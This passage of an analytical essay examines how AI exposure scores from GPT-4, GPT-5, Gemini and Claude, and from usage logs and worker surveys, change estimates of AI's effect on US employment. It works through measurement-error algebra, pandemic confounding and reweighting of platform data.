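Y = βE + other causes

The researcher has only a score M, which is related to true exposure by

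M = λE + v

Here λ (lambda) is how much the score rises when true exposure rises by one unit, and v is error unrelated both to true exposure and to the other causes. λ is above 1 if the model exaggerates the differences between jobs and below 1 if it understates them. A model that only adds 0.2 to every occupation's score still has a λ of 1, because the differences stay the same. This would raise average exposure but not change the employment estimate.

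A regression of Y on M gives the covariance of the two (how much they vary together) divided by the variance of M. The covariance is βλVar(E), because v is unrelated to Y. The variance of M is λ²Var(E) + Var(v). Dividing both by Var(v), and writing κ (kappa, though not the measure of agreement with the same name) for Var(E)/Var(v), gives the value that the estimate approaches in a large sample:

estimate → βλκ / (λ²κ + 1)

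If λ is 1, this reduces to βκ/(κ + 1), the classical result. With a κ of 4, the variance of true exposure is four times that of the error, and the estimate is four-fifths of the true effect. Other values of λ can shrink the estimate further or enlarge it. The table shows the estimates for a true effect of −1.

| λ | Estimate if κ = 4 | Estimate if κ = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | −0.80 | −2.00 |
| 0.5 | −1.00 | −1.60 |
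| 1 | −0.80 | −0.94 |
| 1.5 | −0.60 | −0.65 |

The −1.00 in the first column of estimates is correct only because two errors happen to cancel out. A model with a λ of 0.5 understates the differences between jobs, which inflates the estimated effect of each unit of its score. When κ is 4, the shrinkage caused by noise exactly offsets this inflation. With less noise, the same model would exaggerate the effect by 60%. A researcher who got the right answer this way would have no way to know it was right.

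If κ is 16, models with λs of 0.5 and 1.5 would produce estimates that differ by a factor of about 2.5, close to the range that Yin and colleagues found for individual workers. A difference of that size can arise just because one model spreads its ratings three times as widely as another for the same true differences between jobs.

However, no estimate in the table is positive. The denominator of the formula is always above zero, so the estimate has the same sign as β as long as λ is positive. A negative λ would mean that a model tends to give lower scores to jobs that are truly more exposed. That is unlikely for any of the four models, because their scores are strongly correlated with one another, and a model that had the order backwards should disagree with the rest.

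### What could reverse the sign

A real reversal requires error that is related to some other cause of employment change. *Who Uses AI?* extends the formula to such a cause, A, whose effect on employment is ρ:

estimate → [βCov(E, M) + ρCov(A, M)] / Var(M)

Yin and Ogut take A to be the adoption of AI, but it could be anything that affects employment, such as interest rates or an ageing population. If the second term has the opposite sign to the first and is larger in magnitude, the estimate has the wrong sign.

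This can happen in two ways. First, true exposure may itself be related to A, perhaps because office jobs are both exposed to AI and sensitive to interest rates. That would distort the estimate from even a perfect score, and it would push the estimates from all scores with a positive λ towards the same sign. Second, the models' mistakes may be related to A. One model might, for instance, overrate jobs that happened to be growing for other reasons. Only this second problem can make two models give opposite signs in a large sample.

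Small labelling errors can change the estimated effect of AI on employment, as an invented example shows. Suppose AI has no effect on employment in 100 equally large occupations, 50 of which are exposed to it. Twenty occupations, ten of them exposed, grow by 10% because the population is ageing, and the other 80 don't grow. Rater X labels every occupation correctly except the ten growing ones that are not exposed, which it marks as exposed. Rater Y is wrong only about the ten growing occupations that are exposed, which it marks as not exposed.

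| Labels | Average growth, "exposed" jobs | Average growth, other jobs | Apparent effect of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2% | 2% | 0 |
| Rater X | 3.3% | 0% | +3.3 points |
| Rater Y | 0% | 3.3% | −3.3 points |

Each rater classifies 90% of the occupations correctly, and the two agree on 80%, which is more than any pair of models agreed on for single tasks in Yin and colleagues' experiment. Yet their ratings lead to opposite estimates of an effect that is actually zero. If the same number of errors had been spread randomly across the 100 occupations, both estimates would have stayed close to zero. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) makes the general point that AI-generated measures can seriously bias later results even at 90% accuracy, because their errors are related to variables that matter for those results.

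Errors like these could arise in health care, for example. Many nursing tasks combine mental and physical work, which the models found hard to rate, and demand for nurses depends heavily on the age and health of the population. But nobody has shown that this reversed the county estimates.

Ogut and Yin report correlations of 0.88 to 0.93 between the four models' scores across 682 occupations, which limits how much the choice of model could have changed the employment estimates. These correlations are hard to reconcile with Yin's remark to Northwestern University that the models' rankings "barely correlate". The two statements may refer to different summary scores, since disagreement about whether a task needs added software affects the alpha score most.

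Two models with highly correlated scores can still give estimates of opposite sign, but only because of the small part of the scores on which they differ. GPT-4's and Gemini's scores have a correlation of 0.884. If Gemini's differences from GPT-4 were unrelated to employment, the estimate with Gemini's scores would be about 0.884 × −0.258, or −0.228. The actual estimate is −0.206, so the differences contributed roughly +0.02. They would have had to contribute more than ten times as much to make Gemini's estimate positive. In the county data, the differences between models may be that strongly related to employment, particularly if the county scores were less closely correlated than these. Otherwise, sampling noise is the more likely reason for the change of sign, especially if the true effect is close to zero.

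The pandemic is the clearest example of another cause. Ogut and Yin's data failed a test for parallel trends before 2022. Employment in highly exposed occupations had risen relative to other jobs in 2020 and 2021, as professional work moved to people's homes. When that advantage faded, the decline looked like a loss that began after ChatGPT's release. They also ran their analysis as if the technology had arrived in 2019, and found positive and significant "effects" on employment.

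Leaving out 2020 and 2021 changed the employment estimate to +0.042, with a standard error of 0.114. Dropping those two years turned a significant loss into an insignificant gain, just as changing the model did in the county data. The new estimate is about 0.24 percentage points above the smallest of the four losses in the table, while those four losses span only 0.065 points. In the data on individual workers, the choice of years therefore affected the estimate far more than the choice of rating model.

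Ogut and Yin don't interpret their full-sample estimate as jobs lost to AI. The same caution applies to most studies linking exposure to employment, which Equitable Growth notes can't separate AI's effect from other influences on the economy. Agreement among the four models doesn't solve this problem, because they all rate office work as exposed, and estimates based on any of their ratings therefore also reflect what happened to office work during the pandemic.

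### What standardising removes and what it leaves

Researchers often standardise scores before comparing them, by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation. This removes differences between models in their average score and in how widely their scores spread. The 3.6-fold gap in average exposure disappears, and a model whose scores are all double another's gives the same estimate.

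Standardising also changes how error affects the result. If β now stands for the effect of one standard deviation of true exposure, the estimate approaches β multiplied by the correlation between the score and true exposure:

standardised estimate → β√(λ²κ / (λ²κ + 1))

For a true effect of −1 and a κ of 4, the standardised estimates are −0.71, −0.89 and −0.95 for λs of 0.5, 1 and 1.5. The model with the lowest λ now has the smallest estimate in size, although it had the largest before standardising. Its ratings contain more noise relative to the real differences between jobs, and changing the units can't remove that noise. Under these assumptions, a standardised estimate can understate the true effect but never overstate it.

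This may partly explain why the range was 2.4-fold in the working paper and only 1.33-fold in Ogut and Yin's table, if Yin and colleagues used unstandardised scores in the working paper. Noise alone doesn't fully explain the 1.33-fold range either. Ogut and Yin estimate that each model's scores correlate at 0.90 to 0.96 with the exposure that all the models appear to measure. If the scores differed only in how noisy they were, the employment estimates based on them should differ by no more than about 7%. The rest could be due to chance, since Claude's and GPT-5's estimates are roughly 1.6 standard errors apart if the estimates are as closely correlated as the scores.

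Differences in the shape of the scale also remain after standardising. Compared with the average of the other models, GPT-5's ratings are more spread out towards the top of the scale, while Claude's are closer together there. A standard deviation of exposure therefore covers a different range of jobs for each model. Standardising doesn't change the order of occupations or remove any errors related to the pandemic or other causes of employment change. It also makes the coefficient depend on which occupations are in the sample, because adding or dropping occupations changes the standard deviation.

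Using several scores together can deal with more of the noise. Ogut and Yin split the sources into two groups, average the scores within each, and combine three covariances:

β² = Cov(Y, M₁) × Cov(Y, M₂) / Cov(M₁, M₂)

If true exposure has a variance of 1, the top of the fraction is βλ₁ × βλ₂ and the bottom is λ₁λ₂. The unknown λs cancel, leaving β², and the noise drops out because the two groups' errors are unrelated. The sign of β comes from the covariances with employment. With the four language models, the estimate is −0.264 with a standard error of 0.088. This is slightly larger in magnitude than any of the single-model estimates, as expected when noise no longer shrinks the estimate. Pairing the models differently changes the result by no more than 0.0001.

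The weak point is the assumption that the models' errors are unrelated. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels*, which combines three or more imperfect measures in a similar way, discusses the classical form of this assumption, that the measures are independent given the truth. Language models learn from much of the same text and may well share mistakes. To check for this, Ogut and Yin removed the part common to the models' scores and found correlations below 0.1 between the remainders. But their check can't detect a mistake that all four models make, because it would be in the common part they removed.

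## Checking the scores against records of AI use and surveys of workers

When two models disagree about whether AI can speed up a task, researchers can check whether people use AI for it. They can match AI companies' records of conversations to job tasks, or they can survey workers. According to the Financial Times, GPT-4's ratings best match measured real-world use, although GPT-4 is the oldest of the four models that Yin and colleagues compared.

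That result is weaker evidence than it seems, because a prominent measure of use counts a task only if GPT-4 had already rated it as exposed. Logs from different platforms also lead to different estimates of AI's effect on employment, as do ratings from different models. A national survey avoids some of these problems, but it measures who has adopted AI, not how much time AI saves.

### How researchers match conversations to tasks

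Anthropic publishes the Anthropic Economic Index, a record of how people use Claude. According to Yin and Ogut, a program called Clio turns each conversation and each O*NET task statement into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then assigns the conversation to the task with the closest numbers. Researchers count the conversations for each task and add them up by occupation. The program doesn't look up the user's job, so a dentist who asks Claude to repair a spreadsheet formula may add to the count for an office or programming occupation.

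The index began with consumer conversations on Claude.ai. In September 2025, Anthropic added business use through its API, which lets companies build Claude into their own software.

Claude supplies some of the labels in the usage data, so the data still depend partly on an AI model's judgement. For a report on "economic primitives", Anthropic (2026) asked Claude questions about anonymised transcripts, such as whether the user was working, studying or doing something personal. The methods also change between editions. For the June 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) sampled conversations at a higher rate and introduced a new classifier, so some differences between editions may not reflect changes in use.

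Microsoft's researchers used roughly 200,000 Copilot conversations from September 2024 to score each occupation from 0 to 1 on how applicable AI is to its work. The Claude data instead show each occupation's share of all conversations, which grows with the number of people who use Claude for that kind of work.

### What Anthropic's measure counts as use

Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), in *Labor market impacts of AI*, a paper published by Anthropic, combined Claude usage from August and November 2025 with the GPT-4 benchmark. They call the result "observed exposure", though it measures how much of a job's work people already do with Claude. They also call it coverage, which is the clearer name. Mouchel and colleagues set out the formula for a single task:

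coverage = U × F × a

U is 1 if the task has at least 100 work-related observations, about 0.0025% of traffic, and 0 otherwise. F is 1 if GPT-4's score for the task was at least 0.5, meaning any label except E0, and 0 otherwise. The weight a runs from 0.5, where people only use Claude to help them, to 1, where Claude does the whole task. An occupation's coverage is the average over its tasks, weighted by Claude's estimates of the time each one takes.

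Suppose a job has three tasks that take 50%, 30% and 20% of the worker's time. Claude does the first on its own, helps with the second and is not used for the third. If GPT-4 rated the first two as exposed, coverage is 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.65. If GPT-4 rated the first task E0, coverage drops to 0.15, no matter how many people use Claude for it.

On this measure, use is far below what the 2023 ratings suggest is possible. In computer and mathematical occupations, the ratings put 94% of tasks within AI's reach, but Claude covered only 33%. Coverage was highest for computer programmers, at 75%, and was 67% for data entry keyers. About 30% of workers, including cooks and bartenders, had no coverage.

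Massenkoff and McCrory acknowledge that every step of the measure involves judgement, such as how much use is "significant" and how much more automation should count than assistance. They report that the ranking of jobs hardly changes under many alternatives. But the alternatives they list vary how the measure uses the 2023 ratings, and none of them leaves the ratings out.

### Why the comparison partly favours GPT-4

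The Financial Times doesn't name the usage measure behind its claim or explain how anyone judged the match, and the abstract of Yin and colleagues' working paper doesn't mention a comparison with usage. Massenkoff and McCrory's measure is a likely candidate because it came out a month before the working paper and Yin uses it in her companion study with Ogut.

If that is the measure, GPT-4 has a built-in advantage. Suppose people use AI for 20 of 100 tasks. GPT-4 and a newer model each rate 15 of those 20 as exposed, but they miss a different five. Against the full record of use, they do equally well. Anthropic's formula then sets the five tasks that GPT-4 missed to zero, which leaves 15 used tasks. GPT-4 rated all 15 as exposed (100%), while the newer model rated only ten of them as exposed (67%).

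The real advantage is probably smaller, because the filter removes little traffic. Massenkoff and McCrory report that tasks GPT-4 rated E0 account for only 3% of Claude usage, while tasks it rated E1 account for 68%. The filter would have removed that 3%, so it can't have produced these figures, and they are evidence that GPT-4's ratings track use. If GPT-4's averages for occupations also hold for tasks, it labelled about 14% of tasks E1 and 45% E0. The average E1 task would then attract around 70 times as much Claude usage as the average E0 task. But showing that GPT-4 does better than GPT-5, Gemini or Claude would require the same breakdown for their ratings.

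It also matters whether a "match" means that the scores have the same level or the same order. Mouchel and colleagues found positive coverage for only 7.6% of the tasks they matched. A rater that labelled every task E0 would therefore agree with the usage record on more than 92% of those tasks without distinguishing between any of them. Comparing levels favours strict raters, and GPT-4 was one of the strictest.

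A better test is whether a rater scores the tasks that people use AI for above other tasks. Mouchel and colleagues ran this test on their own index, which combines ratings from seven more recent models. The index beat GPT-4 even though the usage measure contained GPT-4's filter. Part of the advantage came from finer scores, since an average of seven ratings can take many more values than GPT-4's three. They had also fitted one version of the index to the same usage data. Still, the result gives little support to the idea that older ratings generally fit use best.

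The Financial Times offers another explanation, that the models' assessments are forward-looking. Scores from 2026 might match the way people use AI in 2028. This explanation could be used to excuse almost any overestimate today, but it can be tested. If it is right, use should grow fastest in tasks that the newer models rate as exposed and GPT-4 did not. Anthropic's measure can't detect this growth in tasks GPT-4 rated E0, because its formula keeps them at zero. A researcher would have to use the unfiltered conversation counts to detect it there.

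### The people behind the conversations

Unfiltered counts are also flawed, because a platform's users are not representative of the workforce. Yin and Ogut report that computer and mathematical occupations account for 3.4% of US employment but 32% of consumer Claude conversations and 52% of enterprise ones. Food preparation and serving jobs account for 8.8% of employment but 0.7% of consumer conversations.

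If AI helps programmers more than cooks, that would explain some of this gap. But price, product launches and business contracts also affect who uses a platform, without changing what AI can do for a task.

Researchers already use Claude logs to study AI's effects on workers. Massenkoff and McCrory found no significant change in unemployment among the most exposed quarter of workers. But they found that 22- to 25-year-olds started jobs in highly exposed occupations about 14% less often than in 2022, a result they describe as barely significant. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a study from the investment firm Apollo, found a 6.7% decline in real wage growth in high-exposure occupations and no detectable effect on employment. If the logs give too much weight to certain occupations, such estimates will be skewed as well.

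Yin and Ogut tested how much the source of the logs matters. They built ten usage-based scores from different releases of Claude data and from Copilot, then used each in the same difference-in-differences study of 13.1 million American Community Survey records from 2015 to 2024. The table shows some of their results, in percentage points of employment per standard deviation of the score, with standard errors in parentheses.

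| Source of the score | All years | Without 2020 and 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer Claude conversations, December 2024 | −0.116 (0.035) | −0.017 (0.035) |
| Consumer Claude conversations, February 2026 | −0.222 (0.042) | −0.162 (0.047) |
| Enterprise Claude use, February 2026 | −0.152 (0.033) | −0.061 (0.036) |
| Copilot | −0.191 (0.042) | −0.161 (0.040) |
| Copilot, reweighted | −0.110 (0.039) | −0.036 (0.041) |
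| Massenkoff and McCrory's measure | −0.139 (0.035) | −0.003 (0.038) |
| The same measure, reweighted | −0.010 (0.045) | −0.020 (0.042) |
| Massenkoff and McCrory's method, consumer data only, February 2026 | −0.076 (0.043) | +0.069 (0.044) |
| Massenkoff and McCrory's method, enterprise data only, February 2026 | +0.055 (0.044) | +0.025 (0.043) |

Without the reweighted scores, the largest estimate from the full sample is 1.9 times the smallest. Both are based on consumer Claude conversations, 14 months apart. The employment data are the same, so using the later release instead of the earlier one nearly doubles the estimated loss.

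Yin and Ogut attribute most of this to changes in who was using Claude. Between the two releases, 41.8% of occupations moved to a different quarter of the ranking. The estimate from Massenkoff and McCrory's method changed by 0.031 or less from one release to the next, though it changed about four times as much around the launch of the programming tool Claude Code as when little besides the model had changed. But a new tool can also change what existing users do, so this evidence doesn't isolate the effect of new users.

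The comparison is also less tightly controlled than Yin and Ogut suggest. Each source covers different occupations, and the samples range from about 8.6 million to 12.3 million records, so some of the variation may come from which workers are in each sample.

### Consumer and enterprise data from the same company

Yin and Ogut applied Massenkoff and McCrory's method separately to consumer and enterprise data for Claude from three releases. Estimates from the consumer data showed a loss of employment every time, while those from the enterprise data showed an insignificant gain. The same company supplied both sets of data and sorted them with the same classifier, so Yin and Ogut conclude that the difference comes from the users.

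In two of the three releases, the gap is just over two standard errors even if the two estimates are uncorrelated, so chance alone does not obviously explain it. But the opposite signs appear only with Massenkoff and McCrory's method. When Yin and Ogut used plain conversation shares, consumer and enterprise data both gave significant losses.

The pattern also disappears without the pandemic years, 2020 and 2021. The consumer estimates become slightly positive in all three releases, the enterprise estimates become negative in two, and none is significant. At most, this result shows that estimates so close to zero change sign easily. Consumer and enterprise use also differ in more than the users' occupations, because a person asks for help in a chat while a company's software may send Claude the same request thousands of times.

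The pandemic years also affect the other estimates. Massenkoff and McCrory's measure shows a clear loss in the full sample but almost none without 2020 and 2021, whereas the Copilot measure still shows a significant loss. The choice of platform therefore matters more when those years are dropped, because it determines whether a researcher finds any loss. It is also unclear whether employment in more and less exposed jobs was moving in parallel before ChatGPT. Yin and Ogut report in one passage that all seven measures passed the test for this, but their robustness tables show six of the seven failing.

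### Reweighting the logs to match the workforce

To correct for the imbalance in users, Yin and Ogut compare each occupation's share of conversations with its share of employment:

ψ = share of conversations / share of employment

On consumer Claude, ψ (psi) is 32.3/3.4, or about 9.5, for computer and mathematical occupations and about 0.08 for food preparation. Dividing each occupation's score by its ψ lowers the scores of groups overrepresented on the platform and raises those of underrepresented groups.

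Reweighting the data shrinks the estimated loss by 93% with Massenkoff and McCrory's measure, from −0.139 to −0.010, and by 42% with Copilot, whose users are more like the workforce. Each percentage is the effect of reweighting data from a single platform, although Northwestern University describes them as the effect of choosing a different platform.

Reweighting can correct the mix of occupations in the logs, but not the mix of tasks within each occupation. Accountants, for example, might mostly ask Claude about the parts of their work where AI helps most. Yin and Ogut therefore treat −0.139 and −0.010 as bounds on the true effect. This assumes that the choice of tasks distorts the estimate in the same direction as the mix of occupations, and that correcting for the mix of occupations doesn't overshoot the true effect. If either assumption is wrong, the true effect could lie outside the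 bounds. The assumptions are plausible if early users seek out the most rewarding uses both across jobs and within them. Yin and Ogut acknowledge that they can't verify this, because no representative survey records how workers divide their time among the tasks used in the logs.

Dividing by ψ may also be unsuitable for Massenkoff and McCrory's measure. The correction assumes that an occupation with ten times its fair share of conversations has a score about ten times too high. But in their formula, a task counts once it reaches 100 observations, and further conversations don't raise its coverage. Suppose one occupation has 60% coverage and ten times its fair share of conversations, and another has 10% coverage and half its fair share. Reweighting changes their scores to 6% and 20%, which reverses their order even if the original figures were right.

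The reweighted ranking shows signs of this. Statistical assistants, programmers and actuaries are near the top of the original ranking, while customer service representatives, office clerks and cashiers lead the new one. Yin and Ogut interpret the change as a shift from exposure among users to exposure in the workforce. However, the reweighting multiplies each occupation's score by its share of employment and divides it by its share of conversations, so large occupations with few conversations move up automatically. Some of the 93% reduction may come from this arithmetic rather than from removing bias.

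The choice of ranking would affect how retraining money is spent. Yin and Ogut calculate that a hypothetical $10 billion retraining programme using a ranking based on platform users would send $3.87 billion to occupations with above-median wages where more than 60% of workers have degrees. Weighting the ranking by the workforce instead would shift that money towards middle-wage jobs.

The source of the logs also affects a test that Massenkoff and McCrory offered as partial validation of their measure. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics projects slower growth to 2034 for jobs with more coverage, by 0.6 percentage points for every ten points of coverage, while GPT-4's 2023 scores alone show no such relationship. Yin and Ogut ran the same comparison with other measures. Jobs one standard deviation higher on Massenkoff and McCrory's measure have projected growth 0.70 points lower, or 0.38 points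 lower after reweighting. With Copilot data, projected growth is 1.50 points lower. It is 1.74 points higher with ChatGPT data, which are available only for five broad groups of occupations, and 1.67 points higher with workers' self-reported use in a survey. Agreement with official projections is therefore weak support for any one measure, since whether high-use jobs are projected to grow faster or slower depends on the source of the usage data.

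### Asking workers instead

*What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) describes the best alternative to the logs, the Real-Time Population Survey. This national online survey has run since 2020. It added questions about generative AI in August 2024 and has recorded AI use for individual tasks since August 2025.

No one could answer questions about thousands of tasks, so the survey first identifies each worker's detailed occupation, then lists its ten most important work activities according to O*NET. Workers select the activities they regularly perform, then mark the ones for which they use generative AI. The adoption rate for an activity is the share of workers who use AI for it, out of those who regularly perform it. If 200 respondents prepare financial reports and 60 of them use AI to do so, the rate is 30%.

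Unlike a conversation count, this rate includes people who don't use AI, and it doesn't rise just because someone sends more messages. GPT-4 also doesn't determine which activities can count. But workers answering the survey may forget what they used or fail to notice AI built into their software. Bick and colleagues call the survey nationally representative, but Yin and Ogut note that its online sample is weighted to resemble the population, not drawn at random.

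Bick and colleagues compared AI adoption with several exposure scores, including those of Eloundou and colleagues and some older indices. Depending on the score, exposure explained between 5% and 53% of the variation in adoption across occupations, and between 7% and 44% across tasks. If each figure comes from a simple regression on one score, the occupation results correspond to correlations of about 0.22 to 0.73. The best scores are informative but leave about half the variation unexplained. The comparison doesn't show whether GPT-5, Gemini or Claude rates tasks better, because it compares different kinds of index, not different models applying one rubric.

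For most tasks in which workers use AI, fewer than half of the people who do the task use AI for it. An exposure score is the same for everyone who performs a task, so it can't explain why one accountant uses AI to prepare a report and another doesn't. Bick and colleagues found that jobs with low predicted exposure but high adoption tend to give workers a lot of autonomy. Clerical and administrative jobs have high predicted exposure but low adoption, perhaps because of privacy rules or modest technical skills. Adhikari (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence & Labor*, compared seven exposure measures with Claude usage and found a similar shortfall in office jobs.

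The survey also differs from the logs. Across the survey and the data from Claude, ChatGPT and Copilot, every pair of task measures has a correlation below 0.4. Bick and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to how classifiers sort conversations. An O*NET task usually combines an activity with its purpose, and without the user's occupation, a classifier can often identify only the activity. More than 15% of ChatGPT conversations are classified as "edit written materials or documents", although only 2.4% of workers are in occupations that include this task. For a lawyer, the same editing would be part of drafting a legal document. The ten most common tasks account for 46% to 61% of AI use in the chat data and 22% in the survey.

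Bick and colleagues conclude that occupation shares derived from chat logs are probably inaccurate proxies for exposure, and they cite Massenkoff and McCrory's measure and Edlich and Slok's study as examples of work that relies on such shares. Yin and Ogut accept that misclassification is a problem but argue that it can't explain why consumer and enterprise data give different results, because both went through the same classifier. The two criticisms are compatible, since the first is about identifying the task in a conversation and the second is about whose conversations reach the platform.

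### What use can validate

Claude rated managers' work as highly exposed, while Gemini rated its exposure very low. The Real-Time Population Survey seems to support Claude's rating. In late 2024, 45% of managers in the survey said they had used generative AI at work in the past month, nearly the same share as in computer occupations. But usage logs seem to support Gemini's rating. Managers hold 7.1% of jobs but account for only 4.3% of consumer Claude conversations, and management has a lower Copilot score than food preparation.

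Neither records of AI use nor surveys of workers can settle the disagreement, because exposure depends on how much time AI saves, not on whether people use it. A manager who uses a chatbot to polish emails counts as a user in the survey, but that doesn't show whether AI can speed up the supervision of a factory floor. Even frequent use of AI for the task being scored doesn't prove that it halves the time the task takes. The results may also be poor. Anthropic found that some jobs look more exposed and others less once it accounts for how often Claude succeeds, though it relied on Claude to judge success.

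Non-use is even harder to interpret. GPT-4 rated authorising drug refills as fully exposed, but Massenkoff and McCrory saw no one using Claude for it. They still think the rating is right, and suggest that legal limits, software requirements or the need for human checks can keep people from using AI where it would help. Lawyers may use a specialist service that doesn't appear in Claude's logs. A company may also automate a task through an API, in which case its employees can truthfully tell a survey that they don't use AI. Office and administrative work makes up 17.6% of enterprise Claude use, compared with 9.4% of consumer conversations and 11.8% of employment. Surveys of workers also miss jobs that automation has eliminated.

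Usage data are therefore better at revealing ratings that are too low than ratings that are too high. If many people use AI successfully for a task that a model labelled E0, the label is doubtful, but an E1 label may be right even if nobody uses AI for the task. This limitation is serious here because the main disagreement is over whether Claude's ratings are too high, and low use can't show that they are.

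Equitable Growth argues that no one can know whether current exposure estimates are correct, because researchers can't yet compare the predictions with evidence. That is true of the scores as a whole, but researchers can make some comparisons. Bick and colleagues have published their adoption rates, so a researcher could check which model's ranking of tasks is closest to the survey's, without GPT-4's filter affecting the result. Testing the ratings themselves would require timing people as they do the same task with and without AI and comparing the quality of their work. Such experiments exist, but as Yin and Ogut point out, each covers a narrow group of workers and tasks.

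## Why the models disagree, and whether a different rubric makes them agree

No experiment has shown why GPT-5, Gemini and Claude rated the same tasks so differently. Newer models may have training data that covers newer AI capabilities, or the models may interpret the same instructions differently, particularly on supervising people and on software that nobody has built. Two later projects changed the instructions. In one, researchers asked three models how well AI could learn each task, and the models ranked occupations almost identically. In the other, a group at MIT updated the 2023 rubric, but seven models still gave different levels of exposure. The number of highly exposed workers also depended heavily on how much credit the group gave to tasks that need added software.

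### Newer knowledge and different readings of the rubric

Yin attributes part of the rise in scores to information about emerging AI capabilities that GPT-4's training data lacked, according to the Financial Times. This fits some of the results. GPT-5 gave scores about twice as high as GPT-4's, and Claude 4.5, the newest of the four models, gave the highest. But newer knowledge can't be the whole explanation, because Gemini 2.5 is about two years newer than GPT-4 and its average of 0.14 is no higher than GPT-4's average alpha.

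It is also unclear why newer knowledge should matter so much, because under the rubric the rater has to imagine a specific text-only system with the limits of 2023. A rater who does this closely should give much the same labels in 2025 as in 2023. Some changes would be legitimate, since there is now more evidence about how much time a chatbot saves, and added software is easier to imagine once similar products exist. But a model that rates current AI instead of the system in the rubric is rating something different from what GPT-4 rated.

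The Financial Times gives more weight to differences in interpretation, pointing to the split between Claude and Gemini over management jobs. The rubric leaves room for such differences. Raters are supposed to choose E0 if a task requires a high degree of human interaction, but much of a supervisor's work consists of schedules, reports and written instructions. One rater may label "supervise sales staff" based on the paperwork and another based on the conversations on the shop floor. This explanation is plausible, but it is inferred from the pattern of scores, and comparing the models' reasons for their labels would test it more directly.

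In IZA World of Labor, Yin suggests that the models may disagree because the meaning of "exposure" is uncertain. It could refer to partial automation, higher productivity or lost jobs, for example. This describes public debate well, but it explains the experiment less convincingly because all the models received the same definition. That definition leaves room for judgement mainly about human interaction and hypothetical software.

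Training data may also play a part. The researchers say the models are "trained on different data, designed with different objectives", Northwestern University reports. Much of the text about AI at work probably comes from early adopters such as programmers, so a model may have learned more about AI's uses in their jobs than in nursing or retail. However, this would better explain an error that all the models share than a disagreement between them. It could explain the gap between Claude and Gemini only if their training data differed in how well they cover particular kinds of work, which outsiders can't check.

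### How relabelling alone could produce the gap

The models may agree about which tasks AI can speed up and still produce very different averages. Mouchel and colleagues report that GPT-4 labelled 13.5% of tasks E1 and 41.4% E2 or E3, the tool-dependent labels. Alpha, which is probably the average that Yin and colleagues reported, counts only the E1 tasks. A newer model could therefore raise alpha a great deal by labelling some of the E2 and E3 tasks E1 instead.

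The table shows how GPT-4's averages would change if a second model relabelled some of these tool-dependent tasks as E1 and changed nothing else.

| Share of tool-dependent tasks relabelled E1 | Alpha | Beta | Gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.14 | 0.34 | 0.55 |
| One-third | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| Nine-tenths | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.55 |

Relabelling a third of the tasks doubles alpha, roughly the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Relabelling nine-tenths produces Claude's average of 0.51. Gamma stays the same throughout because the second model doesn't label any additional tasks as ones AI could speed up. In the last row, the two models would give the same label to about 63% of tasks, within the 57% to 73% range that Yin and colleagues found.

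These figures show only that the explanation is possible. Claude may have relabelled far fewer of these tasks. It may also have rated as exposed many tasks that other models labelled E0, as its high scores for supervisors suggest. Comparing the models' gammas would show how much of the gap comes from relabelling.

### The objection that AI is measuring itself

Yin, Vu and Persico also question the approach of asking a language model what language models can do. They call it circular because "the technology being studied serves as the instrument that measures its own reach". Equitable Growth similarly lists a chatbot's ability to judge its own capabilities among the assumptions behind exposure scores. If that assumption is wrong, a more careful calculation won't correct the scores.

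The circularity makes it especially hard to track change over time, because each new model changes both the technology being rated and the rater. Economists scored about five times as high under GPT-5 as under GPT-4. AI may have become more useful to economists, or GPT-5 may simply give higher scores for the same work, and we can't tell which from the two scores alone. The paper concludes that updating the 2023 scores by giving the old rubric to a new model would introduce systematic bias relative to the originals.

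One of the Financial Times newsletter's two writers, playing devil's advocate, replies that newer models' higher scores may be useful information if those models are more capable across a wider set of tasks. This has some merit, because refusing to use newer raters would leave researchers relying on GPT-4's ratings indefinitely. But the argument holds only if newer models are also more accurate, which higher scores alone don't show. Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 came out in the same year and gave the lowest and highest average scores, so they can't both be right about the level of exposure.

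The charge of circularity is also somewhat overstated. A language model rates a task by relying on what people have written about work and AI, not by attempting the task and timing itself, and it needn't be the system that it rates. Mouchel and colleagues used fairly small models to judge what the most capable systems of 2026 could do, which they suspect made the ratings conservative. The models were therefore not literally rating themselves, but the scores still depend on a model's unverified judgement.

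Human experts' ratings provide a partial outside check on the models'. Gao and Huang (2026), in *Bounded by Risk, Not Capability*, had four language models rate O*NET's 2,087 detailed work activities for technical feasibility, meaning whether AI could carry out the activity on its own (0 to 3), and for risk, meaning how much harm a failure could cause (1 to 5). They also asked 31 experts from the United States, China and South Korea to rate 100 of the activities. The experts' ratings of technical feasibility had a rank correlation of 0.876 with the models', but on risk the correlation was 0.569 for technology experts and 0.526 for experts in management, law and related fields.

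The feasibility result suggests that people make judgements similar to the models'. But it comes from a comparison with the four models' combined score, so it gives little information about how well the models agreed with one another. Gao and Huang also briefed the management and risk experts on current AI systems beforehand, which may have brought their answers closer to the models'. They chose the 100 activities according to how much the models' risk ratings varied, so the correlations may not hold for all 2,087.

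The lower agreement on risk suggests that the models may also disagree because one treats professional responsibility, such as a doctor's for a prescription, as an obstacle to saving time, while another ignores it. Gao and Huang's separate scales would show which judgements the models disagree about.

### An index of what AI could learn

Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink cite Yin and colleagues' findings as their reason for testing their index with several models. The index measures how feasible it would be to train AI on a task by reinforcement learning, in which a system practises repeatedly and receives a reward for good results. This works best for tasks that are cheap to simulate and have results that can be checked reliably. Writing code is a good candidate because a computer can test the program by running it, whereas experts may disagree about whether a course of psychotherapy succeeded.

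A physical filter comes first, and any task that the rating model considers substantially physical scores zero. The model then rates every other task from 1 to 10 on eight scales, with 10 the most favourable to training:

- how reliably someone can verify the result
- how cheaply and faithfully software can simulate the setting
- how much of the relevant information is available in digital form
- how little the task varies from one instance to the next
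- how few decisions depend on earlier ones
- how frequent and specific the feedback is
- how easily AI can operate the necessary tools
- whether the task leaves a finished product that someone can inspect

The model writes a justification of two or three sentences before it gives each score. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink then convert the average of the eight scores to a scale from 0 to 100:

task score = 100 × (average − 1) / 9

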